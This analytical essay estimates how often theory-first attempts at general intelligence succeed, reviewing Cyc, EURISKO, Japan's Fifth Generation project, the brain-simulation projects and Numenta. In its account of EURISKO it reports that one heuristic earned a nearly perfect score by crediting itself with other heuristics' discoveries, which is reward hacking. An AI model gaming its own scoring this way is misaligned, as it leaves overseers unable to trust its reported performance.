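# Base rates for theory-first attempts to build general intelligence

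## What a theory-first attempt is, and what a base rate can tell us

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do a wide range of intellectual work, rather than a single task such as playing chess. The field that pursues it dates from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the proposal for that workshop, which rested on the conjecture that researchers could, in principle, describe learning and every other part of intelligence exactly enough for a machine to imitate them.

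The conjecture suggests finding the description first and then building the machine. Many research programs have since followed that order, starting from logic, the brain, a mathematical ideal of reasoning or a proof of safety. The most general systems of 2026 came from a different approach. But new theory-led ventures still appear, some with more than a billion dollars in funding, so it is useful to know how often and at what the older ones succeeded.

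### Two ways of working

Symbolic AI, the leading approach of the field's early decades, was built on the theory that thinking consists of manipulating explicit symbols according to formal rules. Transformer's article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes an example from the 1970s, in which researchers asked doctors how they recognise bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. Whatever the doctors could not put into words stayed out of the system. Such programs had the advantage that anyone could trace how they reached a conclusion. But Nguyen, a Google DeepMind researcher, points out in the philosophical analysis *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that they did badly outside carefully limited settings.

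The alternative is to pick a learning method general enough to work on almost any data, train it, measure the result, keep whatever raised the score, and repeat with more data and more compute (the amount of calculation used in training). The method that became dominant is the artificial neural network, a large set of simple units whose connections grow stronger or weaker during training. The network's parameters are the numbers that set the strength of those connections. OpenAI's language model GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and its successor, GPT-3, had 175 billion.

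Nguyen points to a feedback loop to explain why this can work without a theory. The measures AI researchers use to judge a system are also their targets for improving it, and a failed experiment uses up only time and computing. Medical researchers cannot experiment as freely on patients. AI researchers also found "scaling laws", which show that a network's prediction error at the end of training falls as a power of the compute, data or parameters used, so that each doubling cuts the error by roughly the same proportion. A laboratory can therefore estimate the result of a very large training run before paying for it. The curve does not explain why the network works, though trust in the curve may have been a theory of its own. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, called the general pattern the "bitter lesson".

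A theory-first program takes its design mainly from a prior account of what intelligence is, and keeps to that account when results disappoint. Empirical scaling means improving general learning methods by adding compute and data and keeping whatever measurably works. It also uses theory, since neural networks rest on a good deal of mathematics from statistics and optimisation, but its builders give up a theory when it disagrees with measurements.

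### A test with three questions

Real programs are messier than definitions, so it helps to put the same questions to each:

1. Did the theory fix the design before results came in?
2. Did the builders keep the theory when results were poor?
3. Did they aim at general intelligence?

A program is theory-first if the answer is yes each time.

The symbolic research that grew out of Dartmouth counts as a theory-first attempt to build general intelligence. The idea that thought is rule-following came before any working system, the researchers aimed to cover every feature of intelligence, and when a system broke, they mostly wrote more and better rules. The infection program was based on the same theory but aimed only at diagnosis, so it does not belong in the count, regardless of how well it performed.

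OpenAI is clearly not a theory-first attempt, because it has aimed at general intelligence without basing its designs on a theory of intelligence. Its charter, as Franzen (2026) reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, sets the goal of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In its first years the company trained agents by trial and error in video games. It then adopted the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers had introduced in 2017, and built larger and larger versions of it. Later it brought back trial-and-error training to improve the resulting language models.

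DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, is harder to place. Its early research drew heavily on neuroscience and relied on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. In 2017 its AlphaZero system used one algorithm to master several board games and beat the specialised programs at each. DeepMind aimed for general intelligence from the start, but it is arguable whether a theory fixed its design, because reinforcement learning is also a general method that improves with compute. Either way, DeepMind falls outside the class because it did not keep to its original approach. After OpenAI turned the transformer into ChatGPT, Google's laboratories scrambled to follow, as Transformer recounts, and reinforcement learning became one stage in the training of language models.

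That verdict reveals a bias in the test. A program that abandons its theory in time is no longer counted as theory-first, and any later success is credited to the other group. The programs that remain are disproportionately the stubborn ones, so some of their failure is due to how they were selected. To reduce this bias, we can use the builders' stated commitments to judge whether they would have persisted in cases where the theory worked at once and they never had to choose. We can also count the programs that switched separately. Someone judging a venture on its first day cannot know whether it will switch, so the rate that includes switchers is the better guide to how the company will fare. Excluding them gives the rate for ventures that keep their theory.

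### Four grades of outcome

Programs also need more than a pass or a fail. Four grades cover most of what has happened to them:

- General success: the program itself produced a system that does a wide range of intellectual work at a skilled human level.
- Narrow success: the program produced a useful product or tool for limited tasks.
- Contributed part: builders of capable systems elsewhere took up an idea or method from the program.
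- No lasting result: neither a product nor an adopted method came out of it.

The perceptron shows why judging an attempt with a single yes or no would mislead. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist, designed this brain-inspired learning algorithm in the late 1950s, and the *New York Times* told readers to expect a machine that would one day walk, talk and be conscious. By 1971, the year Rosenblatt died, hand-written rules had displaced the approach. Yet today's language models are essentially enormous numbers of perceptrons stacked together. Rosenblatt's program didn't build a general intelligence, but a "no" for that reason would group it with projects that left nothing behind. A "yes" because the idea was sound would make the perceptron look like something any backer in 1960 should have wanted to own, even though that backer would have got no thinking machine and, within Rosenblatt's lifetime,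 not much of a product. We therefore classify it as "contributed part", because the program fell short of its goal but its idea was used in later systems.

Some programs earn two grades, since a project can sell a tool and also pass on a method. Programs still running have no grade yet. A program earns "contributed part" only if somebody can show that builders used its work. Resemblance is not enough, because almost any old idea resembles something in a modern system. For example, in the 1980s Sutton and Andrew Barto described temporal difference learning, a way to learn from the gap between successive predictions of reward. Years later, scientists recognised the same algorithm in the brain's dopamine system, but Sutton and Barto had not taken the method from recordings of dopamine cells.

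### What counts as general success in December 2026

The leading Claude, GPT and Gemini models qualify. The newest are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both from November 2026, and Google's Gemini 4 models, including Carbon and Neon. All are large neural networks. Their makers first train them to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of mostly human writing, then train them further on human ratings and by reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer. OpenAI credited GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra's September predecessor, to this combination of stages and described its training run as the company's largest to date.

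Current models do a wide range of work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model settled two open questions about black holes, designed three original electronic devices that worked, and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. An outside evaluation, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), compared the current models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. It ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it weak at software engineering.

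Two other assessments found limits. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, took AGI to mean a system that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer, and judged Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there. When asked to rebuild a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, the model produced accurate scholarship on 35 works, but its first version was joyless, and it did not identify the problem until Mollick complained. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee.

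Hong's result counts against OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra likely marks the onset of AGI, at least if AGI means outperforming people at most paid work. It counts less against the grade of general success, which depends on the range and level of work a model can do, not on whether it could hold a job. A stricter standard would also be reasonable, but by Epoch's, no program of any kind has yet reached general success, so the top grade would no longer distinguish theory-first attempts from others.

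### Base rates, and the trouble with choosing them

To estimate how likely you are to be late for work tomorrow, you could list the possible causes (a missed bus, a lost key, a sick child), guess the chance of each and try to combine them. Or you could count how often you have been late before. If you were late on half of your past workdays, and tomorrow is an ordinary day, the chance is about a half. According to an EA Forum entry on forecasting, which uses this example, the advantage of counting is that it covers all the causes at once, including those you would not have thought of.

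The base rate is the share of past cases of a given kind that had a given outcome. The reference class is the set of past cases chosen as comparable, here your ordinary workdays. You take the inside view when you forecast from the details of the case itself, and the outside view when you forecast from the record of similar cases.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced the last two terms. Kahneman, in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, traces them to a textbook on decision making that he and some colleagues began in Israel in the 1970s. After about a year's work, each member of the group wrote down how long a finished draft would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the curriculum expert in the group, how similar teams had fared. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished and the others had taken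 seven to ten years. He had known this when he made his own estimate, which was in line with everyone else's. The book took eight more years. By then the education ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and the textbook was never used, so here too, whether the project succeeded depends on whether one counts finishing the book or having it used.

Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figure a fluke. He claims only that a forecast should start from the base rate and then move up or down with knowledge of the particular case. Fox had ranked the group slightly below average, so the right forecast was slightly worse than the base rate. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, describes how people tend instead to treat their own problem as unique and anchor their predictions on plans and scenarios. Founders of AI ventures can easily do the same, because a new theory of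 intelligence always differs in some respect from the ones that failed.

Sometimes the difference is real, and the outside view is then harder to apply because someone has to choose the reference class. Conceptually, a website that explains ideas for clearer thinking, describes "reference class tennis", in which one player points out that books usually take a year to write, and the other replies that this one is a cookbook, and cookbooks take five years or more. A new company with a brain-inspired design could be classed with brain-inspired programs, with all attempts at general intelligence, or with all ambitious research start-ups. The cases in a narrower class resemble the company more closely, but there are fewer of them. In a class of five, one extra success raises the rate by twenty percentage points.

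A base rate also cannot identify a cause. For decades every attempt at general intelligence fell short, including those that relied on learning. Neural networks had a mixed record until, as Nguyen notes, better hardware and large datasets allowed training to scale. The failure of a theory-first attempt in 1975 is therefore weak evidence against starting from theory, because learning-based attempts were failing on the same computers. Comparing the two approaches in the same years and with similar resources is more informative. A forecaster in 1971 who looked at the record of neural networks would have given any one neural network program a poor chance of producing general intelligence. That forecast was right for the programs then running but would have been badly wrong as a judgement on neural networks in general.

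## Programs built on logic and hand-written knowledge

In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had written some of the first AI programs, stated the best-known version of the theory behind symbolic AI. Their physical symbol system hypothesis holds that manipulating symbols is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. A symbol is a token, such as a word or a term in a formula, that stands for something and that a program can store, compare and rearrange according to rules. If the hypothesis is right, a computer with the right symbols and rules can think, and anything else that thinks must also work by manipulating symbols.

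The hypothesis does not specify what such a machine needs most. Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, came to believe that it needs knowledge, and spent almost forty years directing people who entered that knowledge into a system called Cyc. Japan's government instead funded the development of computers that could draw inferences quickly.

### Two programs that ran dry

Much of what outsiders know about Cyc's history comes from *Cyc*, a long 2025 essay by Yuxi Liu, who compiled it from papers, talks, press reports and deleted web pages. Liu calls the essay an obituary and is openly hostile by the end, but most of its dates and figures originally come from Lenat and his company.

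Before Lenat worked on common sense, he wrote AM (Automated Mathematician) for his PhD thesis, finished in 1976. The program searched for interesting mathematical concepts, starting with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb for guiding the search. Under one heuristic, if AM found very few examples of a concept, it tried a slightly looser version. AM kept a list of possible tasks, scored each one for interest and worked on the one with the highest score. It arrived at the natural numbers, the prime numbers and the conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Lenat watched the runs and named what he recognised.

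AM then stopped making discoveries. Lenat estimated that each discovery used about two dozen heuristics, and that each heuristic contributed to about two dozen discoveries. The number of discoveries therefore could not be much larger than the number of heuristics, and AM could not write new heuristics. It drifted into elementary arithmetic, then reported that no task on its list scored above 200.

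Ritchie and Hanna argued in 1984 that the thesis described AM too vaguely for anyone to rebuild it or to tell which part of the program produced its results. In reply, Lenat and a co-author acknowledged some inconsistencies and attributed AM's early success to Lisp, the programming language Lenat had written it in. Lisp suits mathematics so well that a small change to a Lisp function often gives another meaningful function, while the same kind of change to a heuristic almost always gave nonsense.

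Lenat's next program, EURISKO, used a new language that made heuristics easier to alter, so that it could search for better heuristics as well. In 1981 he entered it in a tournament of Traveller, a game of space battles. Most players brought about 20 large ships. EURISKO's fleet had 96, mostly slow, heavily armoured ships with many small missiles, and it won. It won again in 1982, after the organisers had changed the rules. Lenat credited himself with 60 percent of the victory, because he had deleted bad heuristics every morning. One heuristic had earned a nearly perfect score by adding its own name to the credits of other heuristics' discoveries. EURISKO also eventually stopped making discoveries, because the rules it used to find new rules stopped producing results after a dozen or so uses.

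Lenat concluded that people avoid this exhaustion because they can draw analogies from a vast stock of ordinary knowledge. A doctor, for example, can think of surrounding an infection the way an army surrounds an enemy. Lenat believed that no elegant formula would replace this knowledge, so people had to write it in. This was a reasonable theory to draw from two failures, but the hand-written rules may themselves have been the bottleneck.

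### How Cyc works

In 1984 Lenat took the idea to MCC, a research consortium that American companies had formed in reaction to Japan's Fifth Generation project. The Cyc team left MCC at the end of 1994 and became a company, Cycorp.

Lenat set out the theory behind the design most clearly in *CYC* (1995), a progress report published after a decade of work. He described a chicken-and-egg problem. A program that could read would soon acquire all the knowledge it needed, but it needs knowledge to read. In the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", the word "they" means the police. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", it means the demonstrators, although the grammar is the same. Lenat thought that statistics about words could not settle such cases. The only solution he saw was to write roughly a million everyday facts and rules by hand, which he called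 priming the pump, so that Cyc could start learning the rest by reading.

The team began by encoding encyclopedia articles, then realised that it needed to encode the knowledge that articles leave out because every reader already has it. For example, a person has to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump, but half a table is not a table.

Cyc stores each such item as an assertion in a formal language called CycL. Some assertions place a thing in a category (Socrates is a human), some place one category inside another (humans are animals), and others are if-then rules. Most are true only by default, so a more specific assertion can override them. Every assertion belongs to a context, such as modern working life or a vampire story. To answer a question, the program looks for assertions that would establish the answer, then for others that would establish those, until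 it reaches stored facts.

Lenat described a working prototype that used common sense to find errors in databases, such as an employee hired before birth. In simplified form, the reasoning could run like this:

1. A personnel table gives Maria's year of birth as 1980 and the year she was hired as 1975.
2. A stored rule states that being hired is an event in which the new employee takes part.
3. A second rule states that people take part in events only while they are alive.
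4. A third states that nobody is alive before being born.

The program checks whether Maria could have been hired in 1975. The first rule requires that she could take part in an event that year, and the second requires that she was alive. The third rule implies that she was not alive then, so the program flags the record and can print the steps. None of the rules is about errors in personnel tables. The second rule would also catch a dead patient booked for surgery, and another assertion could override it in the vampire context.

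Finding the right chain of assertions among millions is slow, so Cyc's programmers added specialised inference engines, each fast at one kind of problem. Cyc had 20 by 1990, and Cycorp now advertises more than 1,100. In 2010 the team switched off the most general engine because the system ran faster without it. Lenat had held that intelligent behaviour needs knowledge but no sophisticated new control structure. The use of over a thousand special-purpose engines is some evidence against that view, even if each is conventional.

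### Forecasts and results

Lenat wrote in 1995 that he had started Cyc "knowing we had little chance of success". An outside view would have led to a similar estimate. A decade of work made him more confident, and he now described his hopes for language understanding and machine learning over the next ten years as "very high". Some of his other forecasts were only about what Cyc "could" do, but they still fairly reflect what he expected.

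| Lenat's expectation in 1995 | What followed, according to Liu |
|---|---|
| Cyc is close to the point where it can learn by reading | In 2023 staff still checked every new rule by hand |
| It could supply a standard set of concepts for the Web and online commerce | Cycorp released a free subset in 2001 and withdrew it in 2017; Liu found no applications of the version meant for the Web |
| Within a decade it could help check the content of documents, for example by finding topics an author promised but never covered | No such product appears among the known uses |
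| It will help run simulated people with jobs, moods and memories | An arithmetic game has pupils correct a simulated learner; Liu could not confirm that any school used it |
| It can answer one question from many separate databases (a prototype already worked) | Paying customers used it for this |

The last row is the one clear success, and it describes something that an ordinary expert system, a program that applies specialists' hand-written rules to a limited field, can do. The expected learning never happened. In 2006, human reviewers judged correct about half of the sentences produced by a Cycorp system for turning English into CycL.

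By Liu's count, Cyc eventually held about 30 million assertions and had taken $200 million and 2,000 person-years. The amount of knowledge that was supposed to start the learning kept changing. A magazine report in 1991 gave the break-even point as about 10 million facts, which Lenat hoped to reach by 1995. His 1995 article referred to a million hand-written axioms, roughly the number Cyc already had. In 2015, at 15 million assertions, he considered the preparation for learning 95 percent complete. A prediction that learning will start at some threshold is hard to refute if the threshold can be moved. Liu did find one possible sign of progress, a roughly sevenfold fall in the cost of each new assertion after about 2015. Stored knowledge may have begun to make new entries easier, as Lenat had predicted. Or staff may by then have been encoding mostly business rules that customers had already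 written down, which is easier than working out common knowledge that nobody has written down.

The best evidence in Cyc's favour comes from the Cleveland Clinic, where doctors used it to find patients for studies. *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (MIT Technology Review, 2016) gives "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a heart operation) as a typical request. Lenat later said that the project needed 120,000 new assertions, but that 95 percent of the assertions the system used to answer questions were already in Cyc. This suggests that general knowledge written once could be reused in a specialised field. However, nobody published a comparison with a simpler system, and a former employee quoted by Liu suspected that an ordinary database could have done much of the same work.

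Cycorp never published results on a public benchmark. The absence is particularly striking for the Winograd schema challenge, which Lenat himself treated as a key test of real understanding. Researchers built this standard test from pairs of sentences like the one about the police and the demonstrators. Liu could find only four English sentences that Cycorp had ever shown translated into CycL, all of them easy.

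### The case for Cyc

Lenat's defenders do not claim that Cyc became generally intelligent. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of purely neural approaches, co-wrote Lenat's last paper in 2023. Marcus and Lenat argued that language models' reasoning is untrustworthy and could be improved by drawing on Cyc, which can show each step behind an answer. Several current ventures combine the two kinds of system. But in 2015, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had complained that Cycorp published so little that outsiders could hardly tell what it had achieved.

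The 2023 paper also makes the original theory harder to defend. In it, Lenat hoped that neural networks would translate English into CycL, the step still holding Cyc back. Yet he had argued for decades that a program could not understand language until people had written common sense into it. Language models have since become generally capable by training on text, without starting from hand-written axioms, so Lenat was wrong that hand-coding was the only way. Thirty million assertions were not enough for Cyc to learn by reading, and it is still unknown whether a much larger Cyc would eventually have done so.

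Stephen Wolfram gives a more generous verdict in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023). Wolfram, whose own company encodes knowledge for computers in a different way, agrees wholeheartedly with Lenat that an AI needs a great deal of knowledge of the world. He considers Cyc a magnificent experiment that showed logic alone is not enough. He is defending the attempt more than the theory, and that is fair, because without Cyc, believers in symbolic AI could still say that nobody had tried writing down common sense on a large scale.

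Cyc did better as a business than its reputation suggests. MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* (2005) reported that the company had 54 employees besides Lenat and sold services mainly to pay for the knowledge base. Lenat later called it "the last surviving large expert system company". He died in 2023, but in September 2026 Cycorp was still operating in Austin, Texas, offering its reasoning software for hospital operations and supply chains. We grade Cyc a narrow success but not also "contributed part", because nobody has shown that the builders of more capable systems used its methods or its knowledge.

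### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) ran the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project from 1982 to 1992, through a new institute called ICOT. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that the project received ¥54.15 billion, about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers.

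Its theory was that software, hardware and the handling of knowledge could all be built on logic. In logic programming, the programmer writes facts and rules, and the computer answers a question by proving the answer from them. Given a list of who is whose parent and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can work out who is whose grandparent without further instructions.

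This also explains the interest in parallel machines, which have many processors working at once. Several rules may lead to the same answer, and each rule may have several conditions to prove, so different processors can work on different rules or conditions. The planners expected the applications of the 1990s to need a great deal of such reasoning. Haridi and Sundstrom's *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project* describes the logic language as the "link or glue" between those applications and the parallel machines they would run on.

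Prolog, the standard logic language, tries one rule and, if that fails, goes back and tries another, which is hard to coordinate across many processors. ICOT therefore designed its final language, KL1, to work more simply. Once a rule passes its initial test, the program commits to it and discards the alternatives. Keith Clark, a British computer scientist who had helped invent the approach, recalls in his *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* (1992) that he and two colleagues helped persuade ICOT to adopt it.

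The new language suited parallel machines but gave up much of what had made logic programming attractive. Warren, in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, objected that such programs no longer describe the problem, but at best a method for solving it, which the programmer has to work out. ICOT had also done much of its early work on natural language with Prolog, and Haridi and Sundstrom report that it could not use that work effectively after the change.

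#### What the evaluators found

In June 1992 ICOT invited ten experts from overseas to present evaluations in Tokyo. Most were logic programming researchers, and several had personal ties to the project. Clark admitted to "a vested interest". Ehud Shapiro, an Israeli computer scientist, was another of the three who had promoted the new kind of language. He joked that a "Logic Programming Mafia" had stood up one after another to praise the project and urge MITI to extend it (Shapiro 1992, in *Report*). The experts' criticisms deserve more weight than their praise, because the criticisms went against their own interests.

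Wolfgang Bibel, a German logician who had shared the vision of ICOT's research director since 1979, gave the most favorable verdict. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) called the project "an outstanding success". He was particularly impressed by the gains from parallel computing, which in several cases were nearly proportional to the number of processors. But he conceded that by an economist's standard the project would be "a total failure", with an economic impact so far close to zero.

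Shapiro thought that ICOT had reached its technological goals but had not shown logic programming to be better than the alternatives, as its supporters had hoped. He attributed this partly to lack of time, but more to ICOT having developed its applications in an artificial setting, away from people who needed them.

Haridi and Sundstrom, from the Swedish Institute of Computer Science, credited ICOT with delivering nearly everything it had promised, on time, including the first large-scale operating system for parallel computers. They criticised its planning, because ICOT did not follow the computer industry when it turned from specialised machines to general-purpose ones in about 1985. Most of ICOT's software ran only on its own hardware, so researchers elsewhere could not easily use or test it. They also considered a fixed ten-year period harmful to research, and would have made each stage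 of funding depend on the results of the previous one.

#### Did it fail?

Whether Japan's Fifth Generation project failed depends on what one thinks it was for. In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum, a leading builder of expert systems, and the writer Pamela McCorduck published a book that presented the project as Japan's challenge to the world in artificial intelligence. By that standard it clearly failed. Bibel replied that the public had mistaken a long-term vision for the project's targets. Shapiro's 1982 description of the goals supports Bibel. He wrote of computer systems for the major applications of the coming decade and of raising Japan's prestige through original research, but did not mention a thinking machine.

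The narrower reading seems right as an account of the project's technical commitments. The design came from theory, and ICOT kept to it, but the project's formal goals stopped short of general intelligence. By the three-question test, the Fifth Generation is therefore at best a borderline member of the reference class. Leaving it out would remove one of the best-known failures, but anyone who includes it should say that they are counting the public vision.

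The Fifth Generation project is also hard to grade. Other research groups developed some of its ideas, and The New York Times reported when it ended that it had trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers. But training is neither a product nor a method, and the evaluators name no generally capable system built on ICOT's ideas. "No lasting result" is the closest of the four grades, though it is harsh for a project that met most of its technical targets.

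### How much two cases can tell us

Together, the two projects make it hard to argue that symbolic AI lacked only money or time. Several of the 1992 evaluators thought ICOT needed longer. Cyc, which had a different design but also relied on explicit rules, ran for almost forty years under one leader and still did not start learning by reading.

These two programs are much weaker evidence of how often theory-first programs succeed. If each such program had a 30 percent chance of general success, two in a row would still fail about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The two are also not a random sample. People remember them because they were large and came with bold promises, while small projects that ended quietly are left out.

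The Fifth Generation project and Cyc came from the same wave of enthusiasm for symbolic AI, so they are not independent cases. Alarm over the Fifth Generation helped create MCC and fund Cyc's first decade.

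## Programs built on theories of the brain or of ideal reasoning

Cyc and the Fifth Generation project started from the idea that thinking is reasoning with explicit symbols. Henry Markram, Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George instead took their theories from the brain, the one thing known to produce general intelligence. Marcus Hutter, a German computer scientist, used mathematics to define what a perfect reasoner would do. Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher, held that no single method is enough and designed a system in which several methods would help each other.

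A theory of the brain or of ideal reasoning may be false, in which case a machine that follows it faithfully still won't be intelligent. Or it may be true but give no workable method for building anything. The difference matters for forecasting, because another attempt based on a false theory will also fail, while one based on a true theory may succeed once somebody finds a workable method.

### Simulating the brain

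Markram, a neuroscientist, founded the Blue Brain Project in 2005 at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, with a supercomputer from IBM. He was known for measuring how pairs of living neurons signal to each other, and was frustrated that tens of thousands of neuroscience papers a year added so little to the understanding of the brain. He set out to assemble the existing measurements into a working model before anyone had explained how the brain thinks. He believed that if the model had enough correct detail, its behaviour would provide the explanation.

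The Blue Brain Project describes a construction process with roughly these steps:

1. Lay out the shape and volume of each brain region.
2. Fill the region with neurons and supporting cells at realistic densities.
3. Give each neuron a shape and an electrical type, and grow its branches by algorithm.
4. Work out which neurons connect, and through what kind of synapse (the junction where one neuron signals to another).
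5. Simulate the electrical activity on a supercomputer.

Nobody has measured every cell in even a mouse brain, so the software infers much of the missing information from averages and general rules.

In 2006 Markram predicted that the Blue Brain project would probably "outlive all of us", according to Boston University's *Mind over matter*. In 2009 he told a TED audience that he could simulate the whole human brain, with its 86 billion neurons, within ten years, and that a hologram would then come and talk to them. Scientific American's 2015 article *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* reports that he also suggested that the model might be conscious and that the work could lead to robots with cognitive skills.

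#### A billion euros and a revolt

The politics of funding might explain such a change, but nothing in the neuroscience of those three years does. In 2009 the European Commission began planning "flagship" projects of at least €1 billion each, partly to help European industry catch up with the United States. Christoph Ebell, who later became the Human Brain Project's executive director, described a feedback loop in which people at meetings asked for a more exciting text, the scientists promised more, and everyone repeated the promise. In January 2013 a jury of 25 experts, including at least one neuroscientist, chose Markram's proposal. The Commission kept the jurors' names secret.

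A year later, Markram and the two other members of the executive committee cut much of the research on cognition, and 18 laboratories left. In July 2014, more than 150 scientists signed an open letter of protest to the Commission, and the number of signatories soon passed 800. A mediation committee of 27 scientists sided with the critics on almost every point, with two members dissenting. It found that Markram sat on all the advisory boards and also reported to them, and that several board members had benefited from their own funding decisions. In February 2015, the project's board replaced the three-person executive committee.

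The scientific objections matter more for a base rate than the quarrel over management, which has received most of the attention. Many neuroscientists thought that even a perfect copy of the brain's wiring would not explain memory or emotion, just as copying a computer atom by atom would reveal little about its software. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay, whom Yong (2019) interviewed for The Atlantic, thought the plan was circular because researchers wanted the simulation to test ideas about the brain, but would need very advanced ideas about the brain to build it.

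Yves Frégnac, a French neuroscientist who took part in the Human Brain Project, made a more technical criticism in *How Blue is the Sky?* (Frégnac, 2021). He pointed out that much of the data came from slices of rat or mouse brain kept at room temperature, and that the simulated tissue had no connection to behaviour. There was therefore no good way to check whether the tissue was doing anything a brain does. Blue Brain's researchers were encouraged when their simulation produced waves of activity like those in living brains. But much simpler models produce similar waves, so the waves are no evidence that the extra detail was necessary.

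#### How the two projects ended

The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 without simulating a human brain. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, which first appeared in *Nature*, puts its income at €607 million, including €406 million from the EU. The official evaluation describes the full €607 million as EU funding. This appears to be a mistake, because the project's own *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* includes partner contributions in the same total.

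That evaluation, *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), is strongly favourable. It lists more than 3,000 publications, 12 spin-off companies, a detailed three-dimensional atlas of the human brain and EBRAINS, an online collection of data, models and simulation tools that had about 8,500 returning users when the project ended. The project exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets, but the ones it beat most clearly counted the institutions that used EBRAINS or contributed to it, a poor measure of progress towards the original proposal's aim to "emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". The evaluators also acknowledge that work to connect the brain's microscopic scale to behaviour is still at an early stage.

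Frégnac's summary was that he saw "bits of the brain" but not the brain. Some of this work may prove valuable. One team uses scans to model an individual epilepsy patient's brain and help surgeons find where the seizures start. It recruited 356 people for a trial at 11 French hospitals, and the evaluators were still waiting for the results in July 2024. In March 2023 the Commission rejected a request for €38 million to continue EBRAINS, but in January 2024 it granted that amount for work until 2026.

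Blue Brain continued separately with Swiss federal money until the end of 2024 and then declared its mission accomplished, though by then the mission was to model a mouse brain. Blue Brain Project's *Press Resources* reports that the project modelled 70 million neurons and 88 billion synapses, each less than a thousandth of the human number, and employed more than 350 people over the years. According to Blue Brain Project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished*, the models represent an average mouse brain, with simplified versions of the less well-known areas, rather than an exact copy of any particular one. A non-profit foundation took over the tools in 2025.

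Both projects count as narrow successes because they produced tools that neuroscientists use. Nobody has shown that the builders of capable AI systems adopted their methods, so "contributed part" does not apply. They may not belong in the reference class at all, since Markram later told Yong that he had never set out to make an artificial intelligence. But he suggested otherwise in his 2009 talk, and Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, counted both among the world's four largest AGI projects. Counting them as two is generous, because the Human Brain Project grew out of Blue Brain and had the same founder.

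Markram's forecast was wrong, but his theory is harder to judge. A sufficiently complete copy of a human brain might well think, and nothing in either project counts against that. The projects had no method for making such a copy, or even for telling which details to include. The claim that cell-by-cell detail is the best route to understanding looks weaker, because the simulations did not show what the detail was for.

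A new project at Stanford University aims to train a large AI model to reproduce brain activity from recordings, without anyone having to specify its neurons one by one. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the researchers plan to scan about 100 people for a total of some 14,000 hours over five years.

### Numenta

Jeff Hawkins, the engineer behind the PalmPilot handheld computer, wanted to find the brain's algorithm rather than copy every neuron. In his book *On Intelligence* (2004), he started from an observation by the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle that the neocortex, the large outer layer of the mammalian brain, has much the same structure everywhere. Hawkins inferred that every part of it does the same thing, whether it handles sight, touch or language. He proposed that each part stores sequences of patterns and constantly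 predicts what will come next. In 2005 he founded Numenta with Donna Dubinsky and Dileep George to turn this theory into software.

The result, after several redesigns, was Hierarchical Temporal Memory (HTM). Each new input activates about 2 percent of a large set of columns, each containing several cells. The active columns represent the input, and the active cells within them represent what came before it. If HTM has learned the sequences A-B-C-D and X-B-C-Y, the letter C activates the same columns in both but different cells, so HTM predicts D after A-B-C and Y after X-B-C. It learns by strengthening a cell's connections to the cells that were active just before it. Most modern neural networks instead calculate how much each connection contributed to the final error and adjust them all.

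#### A test on streams of numbers

HTM's best-known application is finding anomalies, such as a failing machine or an unusual burst of web traffic. The program predicts the next value in a stream of numbers and measures how much of the actual input it failed to predict. It then compares recent errors with its usual error rate, so a stream that is always noisy does not set off constant alarms.

Numenta published its own test for this task, which Lavin and Ahmad (2015), in *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, describe. The blog post *attempting nab* (2016) counts 58 data streams with about 366,000 records and 116 anomalies in the version of the time. A perfect detector scores 100, and earlier detection earns more points. HyperAI's *Anomaly Detection On Numenta Anomaly* collects these published scores:

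| Detector | Score |
|---|---|
| ARIMA, a standard statistical forecasting method | 65.0 |
| Numenta HTM | 64.7 |
| Twitter's detector | 47.1 |
| Etsy's Skyline detector | 35.7 |
| Bayesian changepoint detection | 17.7 |
| Sliding threshold | 15.0 |

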